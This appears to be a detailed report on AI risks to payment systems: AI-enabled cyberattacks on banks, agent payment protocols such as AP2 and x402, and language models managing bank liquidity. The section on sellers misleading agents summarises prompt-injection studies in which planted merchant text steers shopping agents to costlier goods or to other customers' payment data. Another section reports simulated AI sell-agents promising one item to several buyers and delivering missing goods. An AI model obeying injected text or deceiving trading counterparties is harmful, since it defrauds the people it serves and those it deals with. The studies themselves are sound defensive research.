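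The change from weeks to hours refers to how long defenders have before attacks on a known flaw become widespread. A theft can take much longer to carry out, and the Binance thieves spent months preparing. The ESRB uses "fully automated" to mean that people can build agents into a process that then needs no further human input, not that a model runs every attack alone. It acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited but finds the available evidence consistent.

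The ESRB is particularly concerned about payment systems, clearinghouses and depositories because their users cannot easily switch to alternatives. It wants public and private operators, including the central banks that run T2, to review their defences thoroughly. Shared software adds to the risk because one flaw could disable several large banks on the same day.

The ESRB's report describes three hypothetical attacks without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, criminals rob smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms, some of the crypto firms go bankrupt, and worried customers move their deposits from small banks to large ones. In another, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks and central banks for a long time without stopping any payments. Only the most severe involves an attack on payment and settlement systems. A state disrupts several of them at once, spreads false information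 to frighten the public, and leaks the AI model it used so that criminals join in. The operators' fallback arrangements are not enough to handle the disruption.

### The patching dilemma

Suppose a payment operator receives three critical patches a month. Its only test team needs two days for each, and attackers need two weeks after a patch appears to exploit the flaw it fixes, so the operator always finishes in time.

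Now suppose attackers need only six hours to exploit a flaw after its patch is released. Each patch leaves the operator exposed for 42 hours while the team tests it. With three patches a month, that adds up to 126 of 720 hours. The operator tests patches as quickly as before but is now vulnerable for about a sixth of the time.

Suppose that a critical patch arrives every day. The team can test only one every two days, so after 90 days it has installed 45 patches and another 45 are waiting. It will install the latest patch about three months after it arrived. A second team would remove the queue, but testing would still take two days per patch, so with a new patch each day, attackers would always have at least one flaw they could use.

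The operator could therefore shorten the test or skip it. The table uses invented odds that a patch will take the payment system down: 1 in 2,000 after a full test, 1 in 500 after a one-day test, and 1 in 200 without a test.

| Choice | Patches waiting after 90 days | How long attackers can use each flaw | A patch causes an outage about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test, one team | 45 | Up to three months, and rising | 11 years |
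| Full test, two teams | 2 | 42 hours | 5½ years |
| One-day test, one team | 1 | 18 hours | 16 months |
| Install within six hours, untested | None | No time | 6½ months |

No choice does well in both of the last two columns. An operator that patches cautiously leaves attackers an opening, while one that patches quickly causes its own outages almost twice a year. An operator might prefer the outages. It can usually recover from a crash within hours, while recovering from an intruder's changes to the ledger may take days, although a bad patch can corrupt records too.

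The faulty updates at T2 and CrowdStrike suggest that the risk of outages from patching should be taken seriously. The ESRB cites estimates that CrowdStrike's update cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. If every bank installs the same patch within six hours and the patch is faulty, they all fail together. Installing patches in stages, as CrowdStrike's customers now can, reduces this risk but leaves the last banks to install them exposed to attack the longest.

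Sorting the patches by the systems they affect makes the choice easier. If only one in five affects the settlement ledger and the machines around it, the single team can test all of those fully with time to spare. The operator can install the others at once on websites and office computers, where a crash does less harm. This works only if an intruder who gets into an office computer cannot reach the ledger from there. The ESRB also warns that attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious one, so even a flaw ranked low can be dangerous.

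Another option is to switch the vulnerable system off until a tested patch is ready. In *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*, Morina (2026) reported on 22 October that security agencies were urging organisations to update immediately or take systems offline. A company can do without a file-sharing server for two days, but an operator that switches off its payment system causes the outage it was trying to avoid.

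Regulation contributes to the delay. EU rules require financial firms to test and approve changes in an orderly way, and the ESRB accepts that this keeps systems stable but slows the defence. Supervisors could shorten the required procedure for urgent patches, but they would then share responsibility for any resulting outages.

### What supervisors have asked banks to do

Within days of Anthropic's announcement in April, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank chief executives to discuss the risks. In May, the UK's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said in a joint statement that firms should plan for the new models and reduce the risks. They judged that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", faster and at lower cost, according to *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From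 Frontier AI Models* (Abdulla, 2026).

On the day the ESRB published its warning, the chair of the ECB's supervisory board told the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks to submit an action plan by 31 October (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The letter went to 110 banks (Euronews, 2026, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*). Each plan had to set out measures, resources, responsibilities and a timetable.

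Buch considers the risks much faster and larger in scale but not entirely new, so most of the work she asks for is familiar. She wants banks to patch faster, watch their networks more closely, check whether their suppliers can keep up, and replace software that its makers no longer support. They should first protect systems connected to the internet, but also assume that attackers will get past the outer defences. She also tells them to fix weaknesses that supervisors have already found, including those from the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test.

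The letter asks for procedures that allow quick patching "while maintaining operational stability", but does not specify which should take priority when a bank cannot have both. Banks should review how much risk they are willing to accept as patching becomes more frequent, so the decision falls to their boards. The ECB freed up some staff time by moving its annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027.

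The ECB's latest annual review of the banks it supervises found cyber or other technology deficiencies at 92% of them, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). A deficiency can be anything from a missing document to an unprotected server, so the 92% figure does not mean that attackers could get into nearly every bank. The scores are more worrying because they reflect the supervisors' judgement of how well a bank handles the risk overall.

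In December, the ECB was reviewing the plans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). Buch had promised to compare banks and share the conclusions with them. The three EU supervisory authorities have also issued suggestions on preventing and managing AI-assisted attacks. They have begun asking critical third parties, such as cloud companies, how they deal with the risk, and will use the answers to plan their oversight, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage*. Overseeing these suppliers could matter more than sending banks another letter, because a bank cannot patch software that only its supplier can change.

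### The attacks of autumn 2026

The best-documented attacks on banks began in South Korea, where the first incidents came to light on 30 September. By 6 October, the attacks were known to have affected seven financial institutions and at least 68,000 people. By 14 October, the count had risen to 16 firms and about 100,000 exposed records, including names, contact details and national registration numbers (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The firms included banks, electronic payment providers and cryptocurrency businesses.

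Shinhan Bank reported a leak affecting about 25,000 people, KB Kookmin Bank one affecting 119 and Hana Bank one affecting 89 (Lee, 2026, *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*). The accounts describe stolen data but mention no stolen money or interrupted payments. Thieves can use such data to impersonate customers, so some of the harm may come later.

How much AI contributed is uncertain. Smalley reports that President Lee Jae Myung said "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and that officials believe the attackers used Artex AI, a Chinese cybersecurity tool. She calls the incidents the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector, a firmer claim than officials have made. South Korea's financial regulator still described AI's role as "suspected" on 14 October. Police had opened a full-scale investigation a week earlier,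 according to CNA's *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (2026).

According to Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, the attackers entered through peripheral systems such as websites for loan agents, and the failures appear to have been ordinary security lapses. By 8 October, the regulator had reviewed 555 firms and found deficiencies at 130. AI may have helped the attackers find many neglected systems quickly, but conventional scanning software can do that too, so the speed alone does not prove that agents were involved.

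India's cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, warned in November of attacks closer to the payment system, in which AI-assisted attackers abused trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). These attacks resemble the Bangladesh and Brazil thefts.

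The US press called that autumn's hacking spree "Black October", and reports of intrusions at military and spy agencies followed in late November (Ma, 2026, *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*). Hackers also took marketing data about customers of Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank, which said the theft was unrelated to its recent outage (Boggs, 2026, *Chase Bank customers may be affected after hackers access marketing data*). FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, took some services offline because of a possible cyberattack.

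| Event in 2026 | Effect | Evidence of AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, October | $6.3 billion stolen | Binance's investigation found that the thieves hijacked one of its AI tools |
| South Korea, September to October | About 100,000 records exposed at 16 firms | Officials suspect AI agents in at least some attacks |
| India, November | Unauthorised payments | The national agency calls the attacks AI-assisted |
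| Chase, November | Marketing data taken | None reported |
| FinCEN, autumn | Some services offline | None reported, and the attack itself is unconfirmed |

In a survey by the publication Central Banking, cited by Tronco, more than two-fifths of 45 central banks reported an increase in cyberattacks over the past year. That fits the supervisors' warnings, but the reported increase could also be due to political conflict or better detection.

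### Could defenders gain in the long run?

The ESRB expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as it believes earlier technologies did. It expects the benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years, and attackers to have the advantage in the meantime.

AI could help defenders more than attackers. Suppose a payment program contains 200 flaws, and the best available model can find 180 of them. If the operator uses that model first and repairs everything it finds, an attacker with the same model will find little that is new. The operator can also examine its own code and settings directly, which outsiders usually cannot do. When the software's maker repairs a flaw, the patch protects every user who installs it.

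The example also shows why the gain takes time. Fixing 180 flaws can take up to 180 patches, and a team that tests one patch every two days needs almost a year to test them all. During that year the attacker can look for the same flaws. Some software will not get patches because its maker has gone out of business or its volunteer maintainers cannot keep up. New versions of the program will contain new flaws, although the operator can search for those before release.

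Small banks pay more per customer for security than large ones, because much of the cost of specialists and tools is fixed. The ESRB suggests that firms could share the work through industry schemes. Without such schemes, large banks could end up well protected in the long run while small ones become easier to rob than before.

The defenders' advantage also depends on having a model at least as good as the attackers'. If the operator in the example can use only a weaker model that finds 80 of the 200 flaws, an attacker with the best model can find 100 flaws that the operator missed.

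### Who can use the strongest models?

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave only selected technology companies, banks and governments access to their strongest cyber models, so that the recipients could repair their systems first. Anthropic's programme was called Project Glasswing and OpenAI's was called Daybreak. The first participants were mostly American. Anthropic and OpenAI later admitted some EU institutions, but not from every member state.

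By the time of the ESRB's report, access had shrunk again. Anthropic had suspended its latest models for all customers to make sure that it complied with US export controls limiting them to US nationals, which effectively halted Glasswing. European banks and central banks therefore lost a tool for finding their own weaknesses at about the time the ESRB was telling them to hurry. Anthropic introduced a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, so a European bank that regained the version withdrawn in the summer would still not have the best model.

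Restricting access to such models makes sense because each additional user creates another opportunity for theft or misuse. It also gives defenders time if attackers have nothing comparable. The ESRB doubts that this advantage can last and expects criminals eventually to get similar models through leaks, theft, open release or their own development. It therefore wants the whole EU to have timely access, since admitting only some countries or types of firm would leave weak points elsewhere.

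The Korean attacks raise a further problem with relying on restriction. If officials are right about the tool, the attackers used a Chinese product that American access rules did not keep from them, so controls on Mythos would not have hindered them. The targeted banks might have found the neglected websites first if they had used Mythos. But ordinary tools can also find such websites, and banks can use them to start on most of what the ECB asks for in its letter.

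## What happens when AI agents start payments?

A payment agent is an AI agent allowed to start payments for a person or firm. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank and C&M Software's clients had to steal a customer's authority to pay, but people who use a payment agent give it that authority willingly. The agent can then buy something they did not want without a security breach, and the payment system settles the purchase like any other.

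Technology and payment companies have built several schemes that record what an agent may do and check that it stays within those limits. The checks work well against forgery, but they cannot detect whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or relied on a false claim on a seller's website.

### One purchase from start to finish

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, lets an agent pay while its user is away. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of limited-run tickets, which an agent could buy the moment they go on sale.

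A hypothetical purchase shows the steps in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. Maria wants running shoes, but her size has sold out. She tells her agent to buy a pair for up to £120 from either of two shops as soon as one has her size in stock, and goes to bed.

Before Maria goes, the agent drafts two mandates, or recorded permissions, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay. A separate screen, the "trusted surface", shows them to her, and she approves them with a digital signature. AP2 requires this screen to run on ordinary code, without a language model. Each mandate also includes the agent's public key, so only the software that holds the matching private key can use it.

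At 03:00 one of the shops has her size for £110. The agent prepares an order, and the shop signs it, which fixes the items and price. The agent then signs a final version of each mandate with its own key. Both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's order, so nobody can attach Maria's permission to a different basket.

Authorisation comes next. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that runs Maria's digital wallet, which checks the signatures and the limits and returns a payment token for this purchase. The shop compares the other mandate with the order it signed and passes the token to its payment processor, which charges her card. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

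*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that AP2 does not define or change what card networks and card issuers do. Maria's bank approves her agent's £110 card purchase and later settles it with the shop's bank as part of a net total. When the money moves at the central bank, nothing distinguishes the purchase from one she made herself.

### The other schemes

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe use the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside a ChatGPT conversation. Davidovic and Tourpe report that these purchases run over the ordinary card system and that agent-led sales began to carry a 4% fee in early 2026. Stripe also offers tokens that let an agent pay with a method its user has already approved, without seeing the card number. Visa and Mastercard register agents and give them cryptographic signatures, so a shop can tell an approved agent from a malicious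 bot.

x402 serves purchases that are too small for cards, such as a single query to a database. When an agent requests something that costs money, the website answers with a price, using a code that web designers set aside for payments decades ago. The agent pays and the site delivers. Most of these payments use stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, and settle on a public blockchain. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that started x402, has handed it to a new foundation whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

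The established companies kept adding to these schemes in November 2026. Mastercard's chief executive described a broad partnership with OpenAI (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026), and PayPal's terms for a new type of agent payment took effect on 23 November (PYMNTS, *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

### How many payments do agents make?

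These partnerships are weak evidence of use. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test for their August 2026 security study, so they built their own.

Data on x402 are easier to find because its payments are recorded on a public blockchain. In April 2026, the crypto news site Genfinity (2026) reported that x402's own dashboard showed more than 75 million payments in 30 days, worth $24.24 million, between about 94,000 buyers and 22,000 sellers. That is about 32 cents per payment and $0.8 million a day. FedNow, a small system by American standards, averaged almost 3,000 times that daily value in 2025.

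Even this modest figure is doubtful. The same article reports 156,000 payments a week, roughly a hundredth of the weekly rate implied by 75 million a month, so the two numbers cannot measure the same thing. BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members* reports more than 100 million payments on the blockchain Base from mid-2025 to the end of March 2026. If that total and the 75 million are both right, a single month accounted for a large part of all x402 payments made until then.

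Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured x402 payments on Base in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* and concluded that the number of payments should not be read as adoption. Blockchains normally charge a fee for each transaction, but x402's intermediaries pay it for the user, and the blockchain doesn't show who controls either account. Someone with two accounts and one dollar could therefore send a cent back and forth a million times, recording a million payments and $10,000 of volume while keeping the dollar. Even an honest payment may not involve an AI agent, because a person can set up a conventional program to pay through x402. PYMNTS likewise warned in October 2026, in *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce*, that genuinely autonomous commerce is harder to measure than headline counts suggest.

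### Three layers

Davidovic and Tourpe, in their IMF note, divide an agent payment into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent works out what its user wants, searches for options and chooses one. In the control layer, the wallet, the shop and the banks decide whether the payment may go ahead. The settlement layer moves the money. Davidovic and Tourpe would let AI reason freely in the intent layer but require the other two layers to follow fixed rules.

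One argument against letting language models approve payments is that they are unpredictable, because they pick each word from a range of likely ones. This is harmless when an agent is comparing shoes, but a bank that approves a payment has to be able to show which rule it applied and get the same answer when it repeats the check. Otherwise, it cannot defend the decision in a dispute. Developers can reduce the randomness in a model, but its choices still do not follow a rule that a court could examine. A wrong choice in the settlement layer would also be final.

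AI can still inform the control layer. A fraud model may score how suspicious a payment is, provided that a fixed rule decides what happens at each score. The note presents the layers as a design principle, not as a description of every existing system.

The separation is incomplete because the agent drafts the mandate that will later constrain it. If Maria forgets to name a price, her agent may fill in £300 by itself, a weakness that Aviv and colleagues include in their catalogue. The wallet will then enforce that limit exactly. Only Maria can catch the error, by reading the screen before she signs.

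### When the seller misleads the agent

Language models also read what sellers write about their products, which can include false claims or hidden instructions. Planting instructions for a model in text it will read is called prompt injection. AP2's security document calls preventing it "infeasible" and relies on limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

In an early test reported in *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. With honest product descriptions, it never favoured the wrong product. When one description contained planted instructions, it ranked that product first in all ten trials. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' payment data and succeeded twice. Every signature stayed valid. Ten trials of one task on one model are too few to give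 a reliable rate.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test, mainly on the cheap Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use. Text from a dishonest merchant made the agent look up another person's payment details in 45 of 50 trials and assemble a falsified basket in 28 of 50. It steered the agent from a cheaper product to a more expensive one in 66 of 90 trials.

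Steering is the hardest of these to stop. The text contained a false statement, for example about what was in stock, rather than instructions, and the agent drew the natural conclusion. Checks on the basket could not help, because the product and price matched what the shop displayed.

Paying for a better model did not reliably help either. Google's older Flash-Lite model was steered in 23% of cases, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro in 62%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was steered in 41%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was steered in 1.2%, often because it checked the claim with the merchant, so developers can evidently train a model to resist. The researchers improved their wording over several rounds and reported the results of the last, so these rates show what a determined seller could achieve. A typical shopper would encounter far fewer such attempts.

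They also tried the method on Google's consumer assistant, using a web page they had written. Depending on the wording, the assistant recommended the more expensive item in 7 to 12 of 12 attempts, and never when the page left out the false claim. When they pasted the same kind of text into the chat, the assistant refused it all eight times. The assistant evidently filtered text entered by users more effectively than text it fetched from the web, where a shopping agent gets most of its information.

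Stronger models resisted manipulation better in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation in which agents ordered meals or hired builders for up to 100 customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick, including fake awards and invented reviews. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the dishonest seller when it used hidden instructions. With or without dishonest sellers, all the models favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, so a seller gained more by answering quickly than by cutting its price.

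### Agents that sell what they do not have

Buyers' agents will increasingly deal with sellers' agents, which can cause trouble on their own. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents that both bought and sold. After 30 simulated days, one of five models took over 20 of the agents, and the market ran for another week with ordinary instructions, with sales targets and deadlines, or with orders to exploit other traders. Each combination of model and instructions was run from three starting markets, for 45 runs in all.

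Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. Deadlines made every model do this more often. When agents were told to exploit others, the share of their deals that closed with the item missing or worse than described rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Their simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from items they never held.

The simulated platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Many shopping sites do, and reserving items this way would prevent much of the double selling. Private sales arranged by message have no such safeguard. In a real market, each of these deals would have produced a valid payment, followed by a complaint from the buyer.

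### Retries at machine speed

Agents can also strain a payment system by acting quickly and together. Suppose a system can process 1,000 payment attempts a second and normally receives 600. Concert tickets then go on sale, and 200,000 fans each want one. If the fans buy the tickets themselves over ten minutes, they add about 333 attempts a second, which the system can handle. If their agents all pay in the first second, the system needs more than eight minutes to clear the burst with its spare capacity. The ticket seller's website would probably slow the orders before they reached the payment system.

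Faulty retries are worse because the load keeps growing. In the same system, a tenth of all payments go to Bank C, and one company's agents start half of the payments to every bank. At 10:00 Bank C goes offline. People whose payments fail decide to try again later, but a fault makes the agents retry each failed payment every second and never give up.

Every second, 30 more agent payments to Bank C fail and join those already being retried. The table shows the attempts reaching the system each second, with and without two kinds of limit. One lets an agent retry a payment at most three times. The other lets the agent company make at most 400 attempts a second in total.

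| Time since Bank C failed | No limit | Three retries per payment | 400 a second for the agent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 10 seconds | 900 | 690 | 700 |
| 14 seconds | 1,020 | 690 | 700 |
| 1 minute | 2,400 or more | 690 | 700 |
| 5 minutes | 9,600 or more | 690 | 700 |

Without a limit, the system is overloaded after 14 seconds. From then on, one bank's outage also makes payments between healthy banks fail, and the agents retry those too. During the Google Cloud failure in London, customers' systems caused a similar problem when they all switched to the remaining zones at once.

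Either limit keeps the load well below 1,000, but each has a drawback. With three retries, the agents abandon about 9,000 payments in five minutes, and somebody has to restart them when Bank C recovers. The cap on the agent company protects everyone except that company's own customers, whose valid payments compete with pointless retries for the same 400 places.

Retrying a payment can also result in paying twice. Suppose the shop charged Maria's card at 03:00 but its reply got lost. If her agent assumes the payment failed and buys from the other shop, she pays for two pairs of shoes. AP2 forbids this by requiring an agent to receive a rejection before it uses the same permission again. But this rule depends on the agent following it, and AP2 itself treats the agent as a possible attacker. Aviv and colleagues describe how several cooperating agents could spend one permission at the same time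 in different places, a threat they rate as medium. When a retry goes to the same recipient, banks can avoid duplicates by giving it the original payment's reference number and paying each number only once.

### Who bears the loss?

If Maria's agent buys a more expensive pair because of a false stock claim, she can dispute the card payment. Her bank will ask for evidence, and the mandates and receipts will show that she approved the limit and that the shop charged the price it displayed. AP2 supplies this evidence, but others handle the dispute. Here the evidence favours the seller who planted the claim. On a marketplace, the mandate may not even name that seller, because the marketplace signs in its place.

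A payer who pays by instant bank transfer or on a blockchain cannot dispute the payment as she could with a card, and can only ask the recipient to return the money. Davidovic and Tourpe add that where the law does not recognise settlement on a blockchain as final, the recipient risks a later reversal, for instance in an insolvency.

Payment law depends mostly on whether the customer authorised a payment, and an agent's mistake is hard to classify either way. Maria signed a mandate, but she never approved this pair of shoes. Davidovic and Tourpe note that existing rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorised use from a customer's negligence when an agent invents a detail and misdirects money. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) found no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, and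 no settled way to divide responsibility between parties such as the wallet provider and whoever wrote the mandate. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, attributes part of the problem to checkouts that are designed for a human to be present and offer little support for delegated authority or lasting consent.

The IMF note also lists who causes each risk and who bears the consequences, and these are often different parties. AI developers create opaque models, but users are left without redress and payment companies with failed compliance checks. Excessive speed comes from agents and the platforms that run them, and payment companies that fail to slow them down are also responsible. The resulting overload can affect payment systems and customers who don't use agents. Developers therefore have less reason to prevent these failures than if they bore the consequences themselves.

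### Are spending caps and fraud checks enough?

A customer who lets an agent spend £120 can lose no more than £120 under that mandate, even if something the agent reads manipulates it. Louck and colleagues tested how much protection such limits give, using 2,332 successful manipulations of 27 models.

| What the merchant's text caused | Cases | Which limit stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Money sent to another account | 634 | A list of approved payees stopped all |
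| Price raised above the one displayed | 534 | A cap at the displayed price stopped all |
| Costlier product chosen | 567 | A tight cap stopped all, a generous budget none |
| Extra item added without raising the total | 597 | Neither limit, but comparing the basket with the listing would |

These results support caps, provided customers set them tightly. A person who wants the best laptop under £2,000 cannot set a tight cap without giving up the range of options that made the agent useful. AP2's sample code for purchases with the customer present leaves both limits empty, so a developer who copies it gets no protection from them.

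The researchers also tried asking the user for approval whenever the agent chose something more expensive than the cheapest match. This flagged all 68 manipulated baskets they checked, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of a premium product. All 16 were orders without a stated budget. Users who get such prompts for most purchases may soon approve them without reading them.

Caps also don't limit retries, since a failed payment spends no money. The agents in the example could overload the system without any customer losing money. A cap limits each customer's loss but not the number of customers affected at once. If an update led an agent with two million users to buy each of them one unwanted £50 item, every purchase would be within its cap and the total would be £100 million.

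Banks' fraud controls would detect some of this, but many are based on human habits. Twenty purchases in a minute at 03:00 look like theft on a person's card but may be normal for an agent. Banks could block many honest payments, or they could loosen the controls and make theft easier. Aviv and colleagues also rate tampering with the risk information sent with an AP2 payment among their eight high-risk threats, because AP2 leaves those fields unsigned and they can influence the fraud decision. The ratings assume no added defences.

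Davidovic and Tourpe would require human approval for risky or large payments. They accept that waiting for approval can also cause harm, because another payment may depend on the delayed one.

### Are the volumes too small to matter?

Even if AI agents did all of Britain's shopping, their mistakes could hardly drain the money banks use to pay each other, because retail payments are such a small part of what settles in the Bank of England's ledger. A £100 million mistake would be serious for the banks and shops that had to sort it out, but it equals about one eight-thousandth of the value that settles there on an average day. Payments between companies are larger, and agents that handle those could do more damage.

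Agents that start only a small share of payments can still make enough attempts to fill a payment system's spare capacity. In the retry example, the agent company started half of all payments, and its unlimited retries filled the spare capacity in 14 seconds. If it started only 1%, this would take 11 minutes. At 0.1% it would take just under two hours, and bank outages can last longer than that. These figures are for an invented system with no defences and are not a forecast. Card issuers and payment networks already limit how often a customer may pay, and such limits would stop the retry storm if they count failed attempts as well as completed payments.

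## What happens when AI agents manage a bank's liquidity?

Shopping agents handle small sums, but an agent in a bank's treasury would decide when to release payments worth millions. Other banks count on those payments to fund their own. Language models have coped with simple versions of this job in experiments, but researchers know much less about what would happen if many banks used them at once. Payments would stop if every bank's agent waited for incoming money before sending its own.

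### The cash manager's two decisions

Each morning, a bank's cash manager decides how much money to set aside for the day's payments. In most countries the bank gets this money from the central bank by pledging securities. A bank that sets aside too little may have to delay payments or borrow at a higher rate in the evening.

During the day, the manager decides when to release each payment. Most customers only need the money to arrive on the right day, so the bank can often wait and use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. But payments to CLS, the foreign exchange settlement system, must go out immediately.

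Software already uses fixed rules to release many small, non-urgent payments, according to *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. Harder choices depend on what other banks will do.

### Two banks, two stable outcomes

*The intraday liquidity management game* (Bech and Garratt, 2003) analysed the timing of payments as a game between banks. *Intraday Liquidity Management* (Bech, 2008) gives a simple version. Two banks each have to pay the other $1 today, in the morning or the afternoon, and both start with empty accounts. The central bank lets them overdraw but charges a fee, F, if an account is overdrawn at noon. Waiting until the afternoon costs a bank D, because its customers dislike the delay. In Bech's example, F is 5 cents and D is 2 cents.

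| Cost in cents | Bank B pays early | Bank B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A pays early | A 0, B 0 | A 5, B 2 |
| Bank A waits | A 2, B 5 | A 2, B 2 |

If both pay early, the payments cancel out before noon and neither bank owes a fee. If only A pays early, it is overdrawn at noon and pays 5 cents, while B uses A's dollar to fund its own payment in the afternoon. If both wait, the payments cancel out in the afternoon and each bank bears only the cost of delay.

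Economists call an outcome stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when neither bank can lower its cost by changing only its own choice. It is stable for both banks to pay early, because a bank that switched to waiting would raise its cost from zero to 2 cents. It is also stable for both to wait, because a bank that switched to paying early would raise its cost from 2 cents to 5. This second outcome is stable whenever the fee, F, is larger than the cost of waiting, D. If the fee were only 1 cent, each bank would do better by paying early whatever the other did, so it would no longer be stable for both to wait.

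Both banks save money if both pay early, but waiting is safer. Waiting costs a bank 2 cents for certain, while paying early costs nothing if the other bank also pays early and 5 cents if it doesn't. A bank should therefore pay early only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will. Bech uses a rougher test, in which each bank assumes the other is equally likely to pay early or wait. Under that test, banks pay early if F (5 cents) is less than twice D (2 cents), so here they wait.

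The incentive to wait can be stronger where banks must pledge securities for credit. In that version, a bank pays a cost, C, for each half-day its securities are tied up. If C is 5 cents and D is still 2, waiting is cheaper for each bank whatever the other does. Both wait and pay 7 cents, although they would have paid 5 if both had sent their payments early. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had cooperated.

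Some evidence from Switzerland suggests that the cost of liquidity affects when payments settle. The Swiss central bank first provided credit during the day in autumn 1999. Bech reports that the share of payments by value that settled before noon then rose from a third to a half.

However, a bank has more reason to hoard liquidity if it suspects that an outage may prevent another bank from paying that morning.

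### One agent with ten dollars

Aldasoro and Desai tested whether a general-purpose language model could make a cash manager's decisions without special training. They used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI has since replaced it. They told o3 to act as a bank's cash manager, described a situation in a few sentences and asked what it would do.

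In the simplest test, the bank could spend up to $10 and had two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment might come up in the next period. After about five seconds, o3 chose to delay both small payments so that it could make the urgent one if it came up. It gave the same answer in all ten runs, even though the prompt did not mention costs or explain how the payment system worked.

o3 still delayed the small payments every time when "urgent" was replaced with "important", "priority", "time-sensitive" or "high delay cost", and when the amounts were multiplied by up to a billion. Its decisions became less consistent only when the urgent payment was made extremely unlikely.

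| Test | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent payment possible, odds unstated | Delay both $1 payments | 10 of 10 |
| Same, with odds from 50% down to 0.5% | Delay both | 10 of 10 at each level |
| Same, with odds of 0.25% | Delay both | 9 of 10 |
| Same, with odds of 0.1% | Delay both | 7 of 10 |
| $1 and $2 waiting, $2 probably incoming | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| How much to set aside in the morning | $5 | 8 of 10 |

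Aldasoro and Desai see this as a clear precautionary motive, but the caution looks excessive when an urgent payment is least likely. o3 delayed $2 for certain to avoid a 0.5% chance of delaying an urgent $10 payment, which is an expected delay of 5 cents. That makes sense only if delaying an urgent dollar costs about 40 times as much as delaying an ordinary one. At a 0.1% chance, it would have to cost about 200 times as much. Some urgent payments may be that important, but nobody told the model that this one was.

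The next test added incoming money. The bank again had $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It had a 90% chance of receiving $2 in the same period and a 50% chance of facing an urgent $10 payment in the next. After about ten seconds, o3 sent the $1 and held the $2. The researchers rightly call this not fully optimal. If the $2 arrives, the bank can send either payment and still have at least $10. If it does not arrive, sending either payment leaves the bank with less than the $10 it might need. Sending the $2 would therefore have settled twice as much at the same risk.

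The researchers also varied the chance of receiving the $2, from 10% to 95%. The model's usual answer did not change until the chance exceeded 90%. At 10%, however, sending even $1 leaves a 45% chance that an urgent payment will come up and the bank will not have enough for it. The model accepted that risk, although it had refused a 0.5% risk of a shortfall in the simpler test. Its answers were consistent from run to run but did not reflect a consistent tolerance for risk.

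The last of these tests covered the morning decision. Setting money aside cost 1.5%. The bank had to pay $5 in the first period and had a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. It also had a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of those periods. Delaying the first payment cost 1%, and delaying the second cost 1.5%. Any payment still unfunded in the third period required a loan at a higher rate. After 55 seconds, o3 set aside $5, enough for the first payment, and relied on incoming money for the rest.

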